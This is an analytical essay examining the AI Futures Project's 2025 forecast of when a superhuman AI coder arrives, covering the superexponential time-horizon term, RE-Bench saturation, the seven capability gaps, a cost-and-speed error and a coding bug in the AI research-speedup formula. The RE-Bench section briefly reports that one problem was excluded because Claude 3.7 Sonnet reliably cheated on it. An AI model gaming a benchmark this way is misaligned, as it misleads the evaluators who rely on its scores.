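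titotal's objection was that even a thousand-year horizon describes an extraordinarily powerful system, and that a person given a practically endless amount of time could do so much that no AI should be expected to match it. Since the AI only has to keep up with people, this objection doesn't rule out infinite horizons. The argument still leaves open whether growth is close to exponential until just before the end, which the project concedes is conceivable. Its best guess is that there won't be such a sudden change and the acceleration will show up earlier.

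Lifland told AXRP that if AIs are acquiring general planning skills, they should improve most on the longest tasks, and the slope of METR's curves, β, should flatten.

A calculation with METR's formula shows why a flatter slope would produce superexponential growth. If an AI succeeds on 95% of one-minute tasks and its slope, β, is 0.86, its 50% horizon is 31 minutes. If β halves while its success on one-minute tasks stays the same, the horizon becomes 16 hours. If β halves again, it becomes more than seven years of working time. Each halving squares the horizon measured in minutes, and at a β of zero the horizon is infinite.

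Measurements could therefore contradict the theory well before anyone has an AI with a ten-year horizon. In the AXRP interview released in August 2026, Lifland said the flattening was perhaps not happening yet. That doesn't refute his view, since he expects the flattening mainly at longer horizons, but it doesn't support an acceleration that had already begun at 15 minutes.

### What the recent trend shows

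The empirical argument was that horizons had been doubling faster since 2024. METR's researchers thought this might be because companies had begun training models to take many steps towards a goal and rewarding them for the final outcome. They thought such training was more likely than not to keep growth above its 2019–2024 rate, but warned that it could be a one-time boost, after which growth would slow again.

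titotal drew attention to that warning and to an explanation in between. The new training might have moved AI from a slow exponential to a faster one, with no further acceleration to come. A single change in speed looks much the same as the start of continuous acceleration when only a year of data follows it. The AI Futures Project agreed that the recent speedup was not strong evidence, and said that it relied more on the conceptual arguments.

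The 10% curve does fit one earlier point. Running it backwards from 15 minutes gives a one-minute horizon 23 months earlier, which matches GPT-4. A steady doubling time of six months matches GPT-4 just as well, so the match doesn't show whether growth is speeding up. Once the model adds AI's help with research, the accelerating curve fits the past badly, though a bug in the code for that help caused much of the misfit.

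Lifland has been wary of fitting the term to past data. He told AXRP that he would expect superexponential growth eventually whatever the recent trend looked like, so it felt "a bit cheating" to set the parameter by that trend. He still gives past data some weight because he thinks fitting it is better than not fitting it. This leaves critics with little to test, because how well the term fits past data barely affects his confidence in it.

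In a footnote to the April forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that accounting for the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it would make the trend look more superexponential, but the effect turned out to be the opposite.

titotal showed that the correction slows the trend. METR dates each model by its public release. If GPT-4 was ready seven months before its release, as rumoured, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only one month before, they were really 29 months apart, and the doubling time between them rises from 5.9 months to 7.4. This assumes that GPT-4 was as capable before its final months of work as after them, which titotal also doubted. The effect on the curvature depends on how the delays changed over time, and in titotal's example it made the past look less like acceleration. Lifland agreed to drop the argument, and a note on the page now marks it as mistaken.

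Lifland has become more confident in superexponential growth, even though he withdrew one argument for it and discounted another. He told AXRP that in 2025 he had thought growth should probably be superexponential, but gave exponential and superexponential growth equal weight because he saw little empirical support and knew that many people disagreed. In December 2025 the project said that the weight on superexponential growth should have been higher than 45%. By the time of the interview he put about 90% on superexponential growth, though he was very uncertain how strong it would be. His added confidence comes from the arguments about planning skills and infinite horizons, and he relies very little on evidence from past models.

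### Two curves through the same points

Even if growth is accelerating, METR's measurements don't establish that it follows the forecast's curve. To show this, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the measurements, each with three adjustable parameters.

One curve was the forecast's own, without AI's help in research. Its best fit had a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.6 months, with each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last. The other, which titotal calls "quadexp", also starts at 9.5 minutes, but it begins at about 2.2 doublings per year and that rate rises by roughly 0.2 each year. Its growth speeds up forever without reaching infinity at any date.

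The superexponential and exponential curves are nearly indistinguishable over the past data, so METR's measurements can't show which is right. By 2030, the superexponential curve gives an infinite time horizon, while the exponential curve gives one of a few months. The superexponential curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 33 months (early 2028) and Lifland's in 43 (late 2028). The exponential curve reaches them in mid-2029 and mid-2031, so the choice of curve moves the date for Lifland's threshold by two and a half years.

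The fitted numbers were also quite close to Lifland and Jurkovic's guesses. This weakens the complaint that the 10% was arbitrary, since fitting this kind of curve to the data gives a similar number. But the choice of curve is harder to defend, because a curve that predicts a quite different future also fit the data well. titotal concluded that eleven data points are too few for anything more complicated than METR's plain exponential.

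Lifland replied under titotal's post that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary and that the model would ideally be uncertain about it. He found the quadexp curve less plausible than his own, assuming growth is superexponential. This follows from his belief in infinite horizons, because the quadexp curve is finite at every date. Someone who thinks very capable AIs would only have extremely long horizons doesn't have this reason to prefer his curve, and might favour the gentler one because it makes a less dramatic claim.

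titotal went on to draw six futures, each with a story that excuses its poor fit to some of the data. In one, doublings shorten by 20% each time, and both thresholds fall in mid-2026, which has already passed. In another, progress flattens out at a horizon of ten hours and never reaches either threshold. titotal endorsed none of them. The AI Futures Project liked the exercise and agreed that many lines fit the past, but thought it still worth trying to say which futures were likelier.

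### The schedule of May 2025

Lifland changed the term in an update dated 7 May 2025, which appeared on the website in June. Peter Johnson, another outside critic, had suggested or inspired the changes. The rate at which doublings shorten now varies from run to run instead of staying at 10%. The chance of superexponential growth also rises as horizons get longer.

In the April version, whether a run's trend would accelerate was decided at the start. In the new version, a quarter of the runs accelerate from the beginning and a tenth slow down. The rest start on a plain exponential and switch to the accelerating curve when the horizon passes a length picked at random from a list. titotal gives the example of a switch at 0.045 of a working month, about seven hours, which happens in roughly 15% of runs. About 90% of runs accelerate if they go on long enough, compared with 45% in the April version.

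Starting the acceleration late removes much of the effect of doubling the share of accelerating runs. If the switch comes at a horizon of seven hours, it takes 22 months of steady doubling to reach that point. Reaching Lifland's threshold then takes 53 months in total, compared with 37 for immediate acceleration and 73 for none. Reaching Jurkovic's takes 40, compared with 29 and 45. A switch that comes after the required horizon has no effect.

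titotal saw no justification for the delay. The recent speedup couldn't support it, because in these runs the trend is still exponential today, and the argument about release delays was already dead. That left only the claim that long extensions are easier, which titotal thought didn't imply a delayed start.

Lifland has the better case on this point. He argued that the case for acceleration is much stronger at long horizons. Going from 100 to 1,000 years seems far easier than going from one to ten days, but it is less clear that going from one to ten weeks is. If planning skills drive the acceleration, it should begin once tasks are long enough for planning to dominate, and a delayed start represents that better than an immediate one. He was unsure that a delayed start was exactly the right way to model the idea. The quarter of runs that accelerate from 15 minutes are harder to defend, because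 the argument is weakest at short horizons and the recent trend is also weak evidence.

The schedule also partly addresses the objection behind the nanosecond test. In a run with a delayed start, every doubling before the switch takes its full time, so a lower starting horizon does delay the infinity date. Starting such a run at 15 nanoseconds would push the date back by 13 years. The objection still applies to runs that accelerate immediately. The schedule begins at the current horizon by default, and Lifland instructs anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon to add to the schedule as well, so the fix works only if users make that change themselves.

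Varying the rate addresses titotal's complaint that the model treated the 10% as certain, but the curve has the same form as in April. Once a run switches to superexponential growth, its horizon becomes infinite after a fixed time, equal to the doubling time divided by the rate. With a doubling time of 4.5 months and a rate of 10%, that takes 45 months, and even a run that doesn't switch until its horizon reaches a full working week has an infinite horizon by October 2031.

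## From a saturated benchmark to real engineering work

The superexponential term matters less in benchmarks-and-gaps, the second method of April 2025, which Lifland trusted more than the first. It estimates when an AI will match the best person on a set of AI research problems, then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between those problems and an engineer's job. Only one of the gaps is growth in time horizons, which takes about five doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, the forecasters' median, all five take 15 months at a constant rate, or about 12 if each is 10% shorter than the one before.

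### RE-Bench and the score of 1.5

The problems come from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark that also supplies a few of the tasks METR uses to estimate time horizons. Each of its seven problems starts with working code that an AI or a person has to improve, for example by making a program for graphics chips run faster. Solutions can always be improved further, so METR scores how far performance has risen. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that 0 is the performance of the starting code, 1 is that of a solution by human experts, and the benchmark score is the average over the problems.

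Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks. They left out one because a model can do well on it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it and METR had not found instructions that would stop it. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI in early 2025, scored about 0.6 using best-of-K, which runs many attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one. The forecasters allowed this because people could also check their scores as they worked, but they required that the AI's computing cost no more than a person's wages for the same result.

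Claude had therefore nearly matched a typical person's full day of work, and the forecast needed a harder target. The benchmark's creators had estimated a ceiling for each problem, and the midpoints of those estimates average 1.67. Lifland and Jurkovic set "saturation" at 1.5 to be sure it was reachable. That score beats more than about 95% of the human attempts, and they took it to be roughly what the best person would average. They pictured agents at that level as needing a lot of supervision on real eight-hour jobs, though sometimes able to work for hours nearly alone, and didn't expect them to replace engineers.

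To date saturation, they fitted a *logistic* curve, which is S-shaped, to the record score over time:

score = C ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))

C is the ceiling, k sets how steeply the score rises, and m is the date when it reaches half the ceiling. The forecasters drew C from a bell curve centred on 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The fitted curve reaches 1.5 some time in 2026.

When titotal let a fitting program choose the ceiling as well, the curve was already almost flat, with RE-Bench close to its maximum. Lifland replied that a maximum of 0.5 made no sense when the reference solutions score 1.0. titotal didn't believe in that maximum either, but was arguing that the ceiling of an S-curve can't be inferred from its early part, so the assumed ceiling determines the date.

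Lifland and Jurkovic had written that moving the ceiling by 0.25 moves the date by only about half a year. That holds for ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25, well above the target of 1.5. If k stays fixed, getting from 0.6 to 1.5 takes 65% longer with a ceiling of 1.6 than with one of 2.0, and a curve with a ceiling of 1.5 or below never reaches the target. A ceiling of 2.0 was also generous. Epoch AI puts the theoretical maximum, averaged over all seven problems, at 1.82. Even if the two excluded problems had the lowest maximums, the other five would average only 2.03. By the forecasters' rule of thumb, though, a ceiling of 1.82 delays saturation by only about four months.

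### The date the simulation uses

titotal read the code and found that the fitted date never enters the simulation. Each run draws a saturation date from an interval that the forecaster typed in. Lifland and FutureSearch both used September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic used August 2025 to November 2026, while the fit's own 80% interval ran from early 2026 to early 2027. titotal put the median wait at about 1.8 years for Lifland and one year for Jurkovic.

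Lifland and Jurkovic gave one reason for departing from the fit. They expected it to be slightly too fast because METR had not reported a new record in the first quarter of 2025. Lifland's forecast of a longer wait is consistent with that, but Jurkovic's most likely date, in the second half of 2025, came before the start of the fit's interval.

titotal at first called the omission a clear falsehood, on the grounds that the write-up didn't mention the typed-in intervals. They were in fact in a table in the RE-Bench section, and titotal apologised and withdrew the word, but maintained that the write-up implied that the curve's output went into the model. Lifland agreed that it should have been clearer. He defended the practice itself, since he is strongly in favour of adjusting a fitted number by judgement. That is a reasonable way to forecast, but it means that the first half of the method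 rests on an informed guess, with the curve as one of the things informing it.

titotal also questioned why the method stops at RE-Bench at all. After saturation, the simulation goes back to extending time horizons, with fresh guesses for the current horizon and doubling time. Those guesses don't fit the earlier ones. Both forecasters put the 80% horizon at saturation at about two and a half hours, some three and a half doublings above the 15 minutes of early 2025. Over titotal's median waits, that works out at about six months per doubling for Lifland and under four for Jurkovic, although both had put the current doubling time at 4.5 months. Lifland accepted that the saturation dates were inconsistent with the time-horizon trend. He conceded that it might be better to drop RE-Bench from the model, where it was partly a leftover from a version that predated METR's trend.

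The curve forecast the benchmark itself fairly well. Epoch AI gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 1.13, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and notes that two newer models might have beaten it. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 2.0 that passes through 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 a year later reaches 1.5 in about October 2026. Jurkovic's early dates were too early, as were those of others on the team. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on the RE-Bench question in a survey of predictions for 2025 because they expected faster progress.

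Newer models pass the problems easily by a looser standard. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table compiled from METR's run logs, lists pass rates of 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. The pass mark in METR's time-horizon data is the average human score, so Opus 4.6 reliably beats a typical person's day of work, which is much easier than matching the best person.

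### Seven gaps

The benchmark's creators listed four ways real AI research is harder than RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic added gaps for specialization, for cost and speed, and finally for whatever they had missed. Each milestone keeps the difficulties of the one before and adds another, so an AI has to reach them in order and no gap can be negative. The time horizon is the only requirement that keeps growing, reaching about six months at the last milestone.

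The table gives each forecaster's median and 80% interval, in months of progress at the pace of 2024. The equivalent number of calendar months depends on how much AI speeds up research along the way. The FutureSearch figures combine the views of two of its forecasters.

| Gap | Milestone that closes it | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects that change up to 10,000 lines of code, with clear instructions and tests, at 80% reliability and human cost and speed | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
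| Engineering complexity | The same, changing over 20,000 lines in files that total over 500,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Missing feedback | The same, with no tests and only a vague description of the goal | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | The same, across several codebases that work together | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialization | The same, on the actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
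| Cost and speed | The same, with 30 copies per engineer, each 30 times faster | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Unknown others | Superhuman coder | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of medians | | 42 | 33 | 75 |

Estimating the time-horizon gap requires a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time. The forecasters guessed that an AI at saturation would succeed on 60% of eight-hour tasks, because an AI with uneven skills has to beat the best person on more than half the problems to match that person's average. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 60% shortens the horizon by a factor of about 3.5 by their estimate, or 3.1 on METR's curve, so the starting horizon is roughly two and a half hours. The median target is 89 hours, a little over two working weeks, although the milestone's wording specifies a month. The forecasters shortened the doubling time to three months,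 partly because the trend might have accelerated by the time of saturation. titotal objected that this speeds up even the runs that are supposed to be plain exponentials.

The engineering-complexity gap extends the same trend to lines of code. A good RE-Bench solution changes about 250 lines in files that total 500. Lifland and Jurkovic had rough data suggesting that both counts grow in proportion to the time horizon. A work month is 20 times as long as eight hours, so the first milestone should involve 5,000 changed lines in files that total 10,000. But they wrote 10,000 and 20,000, twice as many.

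For the next milestone, Lifland counted the larger codebase as two more doublings at three months each. He then halved the six months, because code size should grow faster when nothing else about the task is getting harder. titotal pointed out that three months is the doubling time at saturation, so in an accelerating run it should have shrunk by this stage, to 1.2 months by titotal's count of eight doublings. The forecasters' medians imply about five doublings, which gives 1.8 months. Using either doubling time would make Lifland's gap smaller.

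FutureSearch estimated 11 months because it doubted that the trend applied at all. Dan Schwarz, who wrote up the firm's reasoning, argues that a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line codebase is a different kind of task from a small change. If large changes require new training methods, developers might have to make artificial examples of good ones, which FutureSearch expected to be slow.

The largest disagreement was over missing feedback. In RE-Bench, an AI can check its score at any time, but an engineer working from a manager's vague request has no score to check. In the benchmark's original tests, AI agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts.

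Lifland estimated this gap by multiplying three factors based on guesses. He guessed that taking best-of-K away from an AI sets it back 1 to 18 months of progress, that doing without best-of-K is 5% to 50% of the way to handling tasks that are very hard to evaluate, and that only 10% to 50% of the problem will remain by the time an AI can manage huge coding projects. He had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, combine the ranges, and it returned 0.8 to 45 months. His notes convert the 5% to 50% into a multiplier of 2 to 10, but 5% implies 20, and the published interval follows only if the multiplier goes up to 20.

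Jurkovic's median of three months is lower than his own reasoning supports. He thought that best-of-K added four to eight months, that this was about a third of the feedback gap, and that half of the gap would already be closed, which leaves 6 to 12 months. He also compared AI success on METR's messier and tidier tasks. Success on the messier tasks lagged by seven months for tasks over an hour long and by 15 months for shorter ones. Both estimates are at least twice his median. He got three months because he lowered the bottom of his interval to half a month, in case training on easily graded tasks carries over well to other tasks. A lower bound of two months would have given a median of six.

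FutureSearch put this gap at 18 months, and Schwarz offered a rough intuition for why. If a software task takes a person six months, it is hard to see how developers could spend much less than six months building an AI that can do it, because people would need about that long to write examples or check the output. This argument assumes that an AI has to train on long tasks to do them. Lifland expected an AI to get the skills for long projects mostly from sub-tasks it had already learned to complete. He admitted that benchmark progress had repeatedly had less real-world impact than he expected, which is why his interval stretches to 45 months.

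None of the forecasters expected much delay from parallel projects or specialization, because an AI that had reached the earlier milestones would have most of the skills needed. Jurkovic thought AIs would probably be best at AI research.

The gap for unknowns is harder to assess because nobody can justify a specific number of months for problems they haven't thought of. Lifland and Jurkovic gave no reasoning beyond that label. FutureSearch's published reasoning for its 14.7 months repeats its reasoning about missing feedback word for word, so the two estimates may partly count the same difficulty twice. Schwarz's post names a separate possible difficulty, communication between agents. Even with a clear assignment such as speeding up one program, a team has to decide which approach to try first, who does which part and how to combine the results.

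### Thirty times faster, with thirty times as many copies

The cost-and-speed estimate contained an error that Lifland later corrected. He started from Epoch AI data in which the price of a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. On RE-Bench itself, the cost of a given score fell tenfold in the four months between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but he discounted that drop as unusually large. A 30-fold cut would take about four months at the fastest rate he considered (10,000-fold a year) and 18 months at the slowest (tenfold a year). He widened this range to between one and 48 months, with a median of 6.9.

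The error was to assume that a 30-fold cut in the cost of a job would be enough for a superhuman coder, which requires 30 copies for each engineer. An AI that needs a thirtieth of the text to finish a job is 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper per job, but each copy still costs as much per hour to run, so the company can't afford any more copies than before.

In December 2025, a correction in Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up redid the calculation by converting speed into an equivalent number of copies, assuming that making workers ten times faster is equivalent to having a hundred times as many. A 30-fold speedup is then equivalent to 900 times as many copies, so running 30 copies at that speed requires a 27,000-fold increase in labour. On the RE-Bench trend, efficiency rises tenfold every four months, which counts as a hundredfold gain in labour, and the increase takes 0.7 years. On the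 price trend, the company gets 15 times as many copies and twice the speed every nine months, a 60-fold gain, and the increase takes 1.9 years. The answer isn't very sensitive to the conversion. If a tenfold speedup counted only as ten times as many copies, the two trends would give 1.0 and 1.5 years.

Lifland's 6.9 months should therefore have been roughly 9 to 22. This raises the sum of his medians from 42 months to between 45 and 58. Jurkovic had basically adopted Lifland's reasoning, so his six-month estimate needs the same correction. The four-month allowance in the time-horizon-extension method comes from the same estimate and would grow proportionally to between 5 and 13 months.

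FutureSearch avoided this mistake. Its forecasters considered the case in which cost and speed each have to improve 30-fold, a combined 900-fold gain that would take about three years if costs fell tenfold a year. They thought this estimate was too pessimistic because AIs would already be several times faster than people. Their median of 13.5 months is within the corrected range, so most of the disagreement about this gap was due to Lifland's error.

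### Adding the gaps

The sums in the table give a rough idea of scale, but the simulation adds whole distributions, and the median of a sum of lognormals is usually higher than the sum of their medians. titotal noted this when explaining why a calculation from central values only approximates the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two independent gaps is equally likely to take 1, 3 or 20 months. The two medians add up to 6 months, but five of the nine equally likely combinations include at least one 20, so the median total is 21 months. With seven gaps, a run is even more likely to contain at least one long delay.

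If the two gaps always take the same length of time, the total is 2, 6 or 40 months and the median is 6 again. Lifland and Jurkovic's model is between these cases. In each run, the program draws one number per gap from a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.7 between the numbers, and uses each number's percentile to pick the length of that gap. The correlation keeps the median fairly close to the simple sum but makes very short and very long totals more common. By a rough calculation from Lifland's intervals, his median total is a little over 50 months, compared with the simple sum of 42.

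Assuming a correlation is defensible, because a general weakness such as poor planning would slow an AI down at several milestones. But the forecasters had no data for estimating its value, which they set at 0.7. They also couldn't test the gaps themselves. Each milestone is measurable in principle, but the forecasters acknowledge in their write-up that no benchmark yet existed that could show when an AI had reached one.

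FutureSearch's later date comes almost entirely from the gaps after the first. It used the same saturation interval as Lifland, and its first gap, for time horizon, was about five months shorter than his. Schwarz compares the firm's other estimates with the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's and finds 14 extra months for missing feedback, 10 for unknowns, 8 for engineering complexity and 7 for cost and speed. If saturation came around the start of 2027, 75 more months at the 2024 pace would end in 2033. The simulation also includes AI's help with research, a later slowdown in the growth of computing, and the spread of the intervals, and its median for FutureSearch was January 2032.

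The December correction removes the cost-and-speed part of that difference. The rest depends mainly on whether skills learned on well-specified tasks carry over to vague ones, and on how much time to allow for surprises.

### Whether the list is complete

One objection to any list of gaps is that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so they notice more gaps once an AI has crossed the ones they listed. For example, many people once thought that playing chess well would take general intelligence. Lifland accepted this as a warning, but thought earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from real work. The model allows for missed gaps by including a gap for unknowns, which is 13% of the sum for Lifland, 9% for Jurkovic and 20% for FutureSearch.

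Benchmarks do develop new flaws as AIs improve. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of scientific code. After accuracy on it had saturated, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* found flaws in what it measured that would have been difficult to anticipate with less capable agents. The problem that Lifland and Jurkovic excluded because Claude cheated on it is a similar case.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives more direct evidence about companies' own tasks. The post is by a researcher at this AI safety organisation who ran agents on very large software engineering (SWE) projects. He estimated that the 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer than on METR's suite for tasks that need few new ideas and that an AI can easily check for itself. He had expected it to be four times longer. He thought the horizon on randomly chosen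 internal tasks at AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this difference was not growing quickly.

The explanation is that an AI can write its own tests and use them over a very long run to correct most of its mistakes. In his trials, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on projects that might take people 3 to 30 years, although the code was low quality. On a harder problem, improving something in AI research that engineers had already optimised well, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue.

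These estimates allow a rough check of the forecasters' numbers. Tasks with clear instructions and tests are close to the first milestone, and an AI that has closed the specialization gap must be able to handle companies' own tasks. Together, the two factors make the horizon on the first kind of task 40 to 60 times longer than on the second, a difference of between five and six doublings. At three months per doubling, that is 16 to 18 months of progress. For the four gaps between those two points, Lifland allowed a total of 12 months, Jurkovic 8 and FutureSearch 34.

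This check is rough because it relies on one researcher's estimates at 50% reliability. He thought the horizon on easily checked tasks was far shorter at 90%, so the difference may be smaller at the 80% that the forecast uses. Still, the check suggests that Lifland and Jurkovic underestimated how much the lack of feedback matters. They may also have overestimated how long the first milestone would take. By March 2026, the Redwood researcher put the 50% horizon on easily checked tasks at somewhere between a month and several years. The list itself held up in this case, but its estimates appear to have been off in opposite directions.

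He found that AIs often lacked judgement about engineering, such as how to structure code well, and that this limited code quality even when the task was very well specified. This weakness isn't on the list, so the forecast can only count it under unknowns. The definition of a superhuman coder leaves out research taste, but an AI can't match a company's best engineer without good engineering judgement. He also thought that this judgement was improving substantially more slowly than general ability to act as an agent. If so, Lifland's five and a half months for everything not on his list was probably too short.

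## The assumed speedup of research by AI

Both April 2025 methods first estimate how much progress remains before a superhuman coder, and the simulation then converts that amount into a date. The unit is the 2024-month, the progress AI made in one month at the pace of 2024. On the plain trend, Lifland's estimate is 77 of these months (73 for the doublings and 4 for cost and speed) and Jurkovic's is 49. If progress kept to its 2024 pace, each 2024-month would take one calendar month. Lifland and Jurkovic expected progress to speed up, because AI would help more with AI research as it improved.

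The timelines models represent AI's help with research as a *progress multiplier*, or how many times faster software progress is with AI than without it. Software progress means better algorithms and training methods, which get more out of the same chips. With a multiplier of 2, researchers make as much software progress in one month as they would in two months without AI.

Each run uses one speedup multiplier for today and another for when the superhuman coder arrives. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 had made software progress 3% to 30% faster. The geometric mean of those gains is just under 10%, so the multiplier starts at about 1.1. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's median estimate is 8.5, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 40, and Jurkovic's is 5.5, with an interval of 2 to 20. Both drew on their work for the separate takeoff forecast, and neither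 estimate is based on a measurement.

The multiplier is only 8.5 for a company that can run thirty copies per engineer, each thirty times faster, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, and experiments need chips. In an example from Lifland and Jurkovic, a 50% rise in researchers' productivity speeds up software progress by only 15% because compute is limited.

AI help doesn't make chips arrive any sooner in this model. The forecasters assumed that in 2024 half of AI progress came from software and half from growth in compute, so the model averages the two:

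total speed = (software multiplier + 1) ÷ 2

Even with a superhuman coder and a multiplier of 8.5, AI as a whole therefore progresses 4.75 times faster than in 2024.

### The daily loop

For each simulated day, the code calculates the fraction of the distance covered so far, uses that fraction to find the software multiplier, averages the multiplier with compute, and adds the result to the distance covered. It stops when the run has covered the whole distance.

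In a plain-trend run with Lifland's median values, the first calendar day adds 1.05 days of progress. Each later day starts slightly further along, so it adds slightly more. The first half of the distance takes about 28 months and the second half only 13. By the end, each calendar day adds nearly five days of progress. The speedup shortens the 77 months to 40, before the program subtracts the internal lead.

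As titotal points out, calculus can replace the loop, though the result is awkward to adapt when other settings change. If m0 is the multiplier at the start and mf the multiplier at the superhuman coder, the calendar time is this share of the distance:

share = 2 ÷ ln(mf ÷ m0) × ln( mf × (1 + m0) ÷ (m0 × (1 + mf)) )

With Lifland's median multipliers, AI help cuts the time to a superhuman coder to 52% of what it would otherwise be, and with Jurkovic's to 60%. These shares are the same however far away the superhuman coder is, ignoring a slowdown that the model imposes from about 2028. An error in the doubling time or the required horizon therefore moves the date by only a little over half as much as it would without the help.

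In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, the loop applies to the gaps that remain after AI has saturated RE-Bench. Jurkovic guessed that agents at that point would be about twice as useful as those of 2024 and would make software progress 5% to 60% faster than in 2024, which gives a median starting multiplier of 1.17. The discount is about the same size. When titotal compared Lifland's simulations of this method with and without the AI speedup, the median arrival date was four years later without it.

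### The formula in the code and the formula Lifland intended

The multiplier's path between its two endpoints affects the date as well. If p is the distance covered so far and pf the full distance, the April code used:

m = m0 × (mf ÷ m0)^(p ÷ pf)

This is exponential growth from m0 to mf. The original write-up described it accurately, as a rate that rises exponentially from the starting value to the final one. But Lifland had meant the exponential growth to apply only to the part of the multiplier that AI contributes, which is the multiplier minus one:

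m = 1 + (m0 − 1) × ((mf − 1) ÷ (m0 − 1))^(p ÷ pf)

He reasoned that going from a 10% speedup to a 20% one should be about as hard for AI as going from 20% to 40%. Under the intended formula, the speedup grows from 10% to 750%, a factor of 75, and most of the increase comes late. The coded formula instead applies the growth to the whole multiplier, which rises from 1.1 to 8.5, a factor of only 7.7, so much more of the increase comes early. After a tenth of the distance, the speedup is 15% under the intended formula and 35% under the coded one.

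The gap is wider at the halfway point, the example in the correction that Lifland and Jurkovic added to their page in December 2025. The coded multiplier there is the square root of 1.1 × 8.5, or 3.06. The intended one is 1 plus the square root of 0.1 × 7.5, or 1.87. After the model averages the multiplier with compute, total progress runs at 2.0 times the 2024 pace with the bug and 1.4 times without it.

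The table gives the effect on calendar time at the forecasters' median values. It leaves out the internal lead and the later slowdown.

| Run | Distance in 2024-months | Calendar months as coded | Calendar months as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, plain trend | 77 | 40 | 50 |
| Lifland, accelerating trend | 41 | 21 | 27 |
| Jurkovic, plain trend | 49 | 29 | 34 |
| Jurkovic, accelerating trend | 33 | 20 | 23 |

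The dates from the coded column are within two months of the program's own output. For the April model at Lifland's median values, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives September 2028 on the plain trend and January 2027 on the accelerating one. The table gives July 2028 and December 2026 when the times are counted from April 2025 and the internal lead is subtracted. The slowdown accounts for most of the two-month difference on the plain trend.

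Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the bug shifts the median arrival date by about nine months. That fits the table, where the bug shifts Lifland's median by 10 months on the plain trend and 6 on the accelerating one. The slowdown makes the 10-month shift larger.

The code and the published medians support Lifland's statement that he intended the second formula. The code stores each multiplier with one already subtracted, which would be an odd choice for someone planning to use the first formula. A lognormal multiplier with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 40 would have a median of 10. If the gain (the multiplier minus one) is lognormal instead, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 39, the median multiplier is about 8.6, close to the 8.5 that Lifland gave. Jurkovic's figures show the same pattern.

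Even with the formula corrected, the forecast depends on the superhuman coder's multiplier, which is a guess. Lifland's range for it runs from 2.5 to 40. With the intended formula, his plain-trend run takes 63 months at 2.5 and 39 months at 40. That two-year difference is more than twice the effect of the bug.

### Running the model backwards

The bug came to light when titotal ran the loop in reverse, using negative daily steps. The equations treat April 2025 like any other date, so a simulation started in 2022 should give the same results for the years since then, and a backward run should reproduce the past.

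The model put the multiplier on the speed of AI progress in 2022 at about 0.6, which would mean that progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. titotal compared this with Jurkovic's estimate, in the same write-up, that AI tools had sped up software progress by 3% to 30%, and the two are incompatible. A multiplier below one also makes no sense under the forecasters' own definition, in which one means no help from AI.

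Titotal's figure of 0.6 understates the contradiction because it is the total speed, with compute averaged in. Jurkovic's estimate was about the software multiplier alone, which at his median values is between about 0.25 and 0.4 for the start of 2022. For earlier dates, the multiplier falls towards zero and the total speed towards one half.

titotal had a good explanation of what went wrong. The forecasters seem to have thought that a present-day value of 1.1 would build their estimate of past help into the model. But on the coded formula only ratios between multipliers matter, so a value of 1.1 today says nothing unless the value for 2022 is 1. To get both from that formula, titotal calculated, the superhuman coder's multiplier would have to be about 1.17, which is hardly any speedup at all. titotal concluded that the equation itself was bad.

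In a June 2025 comment on the critique, Lifland said the team hadn't had a chance to look closely at this part and that the size of the speedup seemed intuitively reasonable to him. Another commenter suggested fixing the model by keeping the human contribution constant and letting only the AI contribution grow exponentially. Lifland had meant to write that formula, and by December he had traced the problem to the code and taken responsibility for it. He also acknowledged that nobody on the team had run the model backwards before publishing it, and that doing so would have caught the bug.

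The intended formula removes the contradiction. For earlier dates, the AI contribution shrinks towards zero and the multiplier towards one. At Jurkovic's median values, the multiplier for the start of 2022 is below 1.01, so software progress in April 2025 is about 10% faster than it was then, well inside his range of 3% to 30%.

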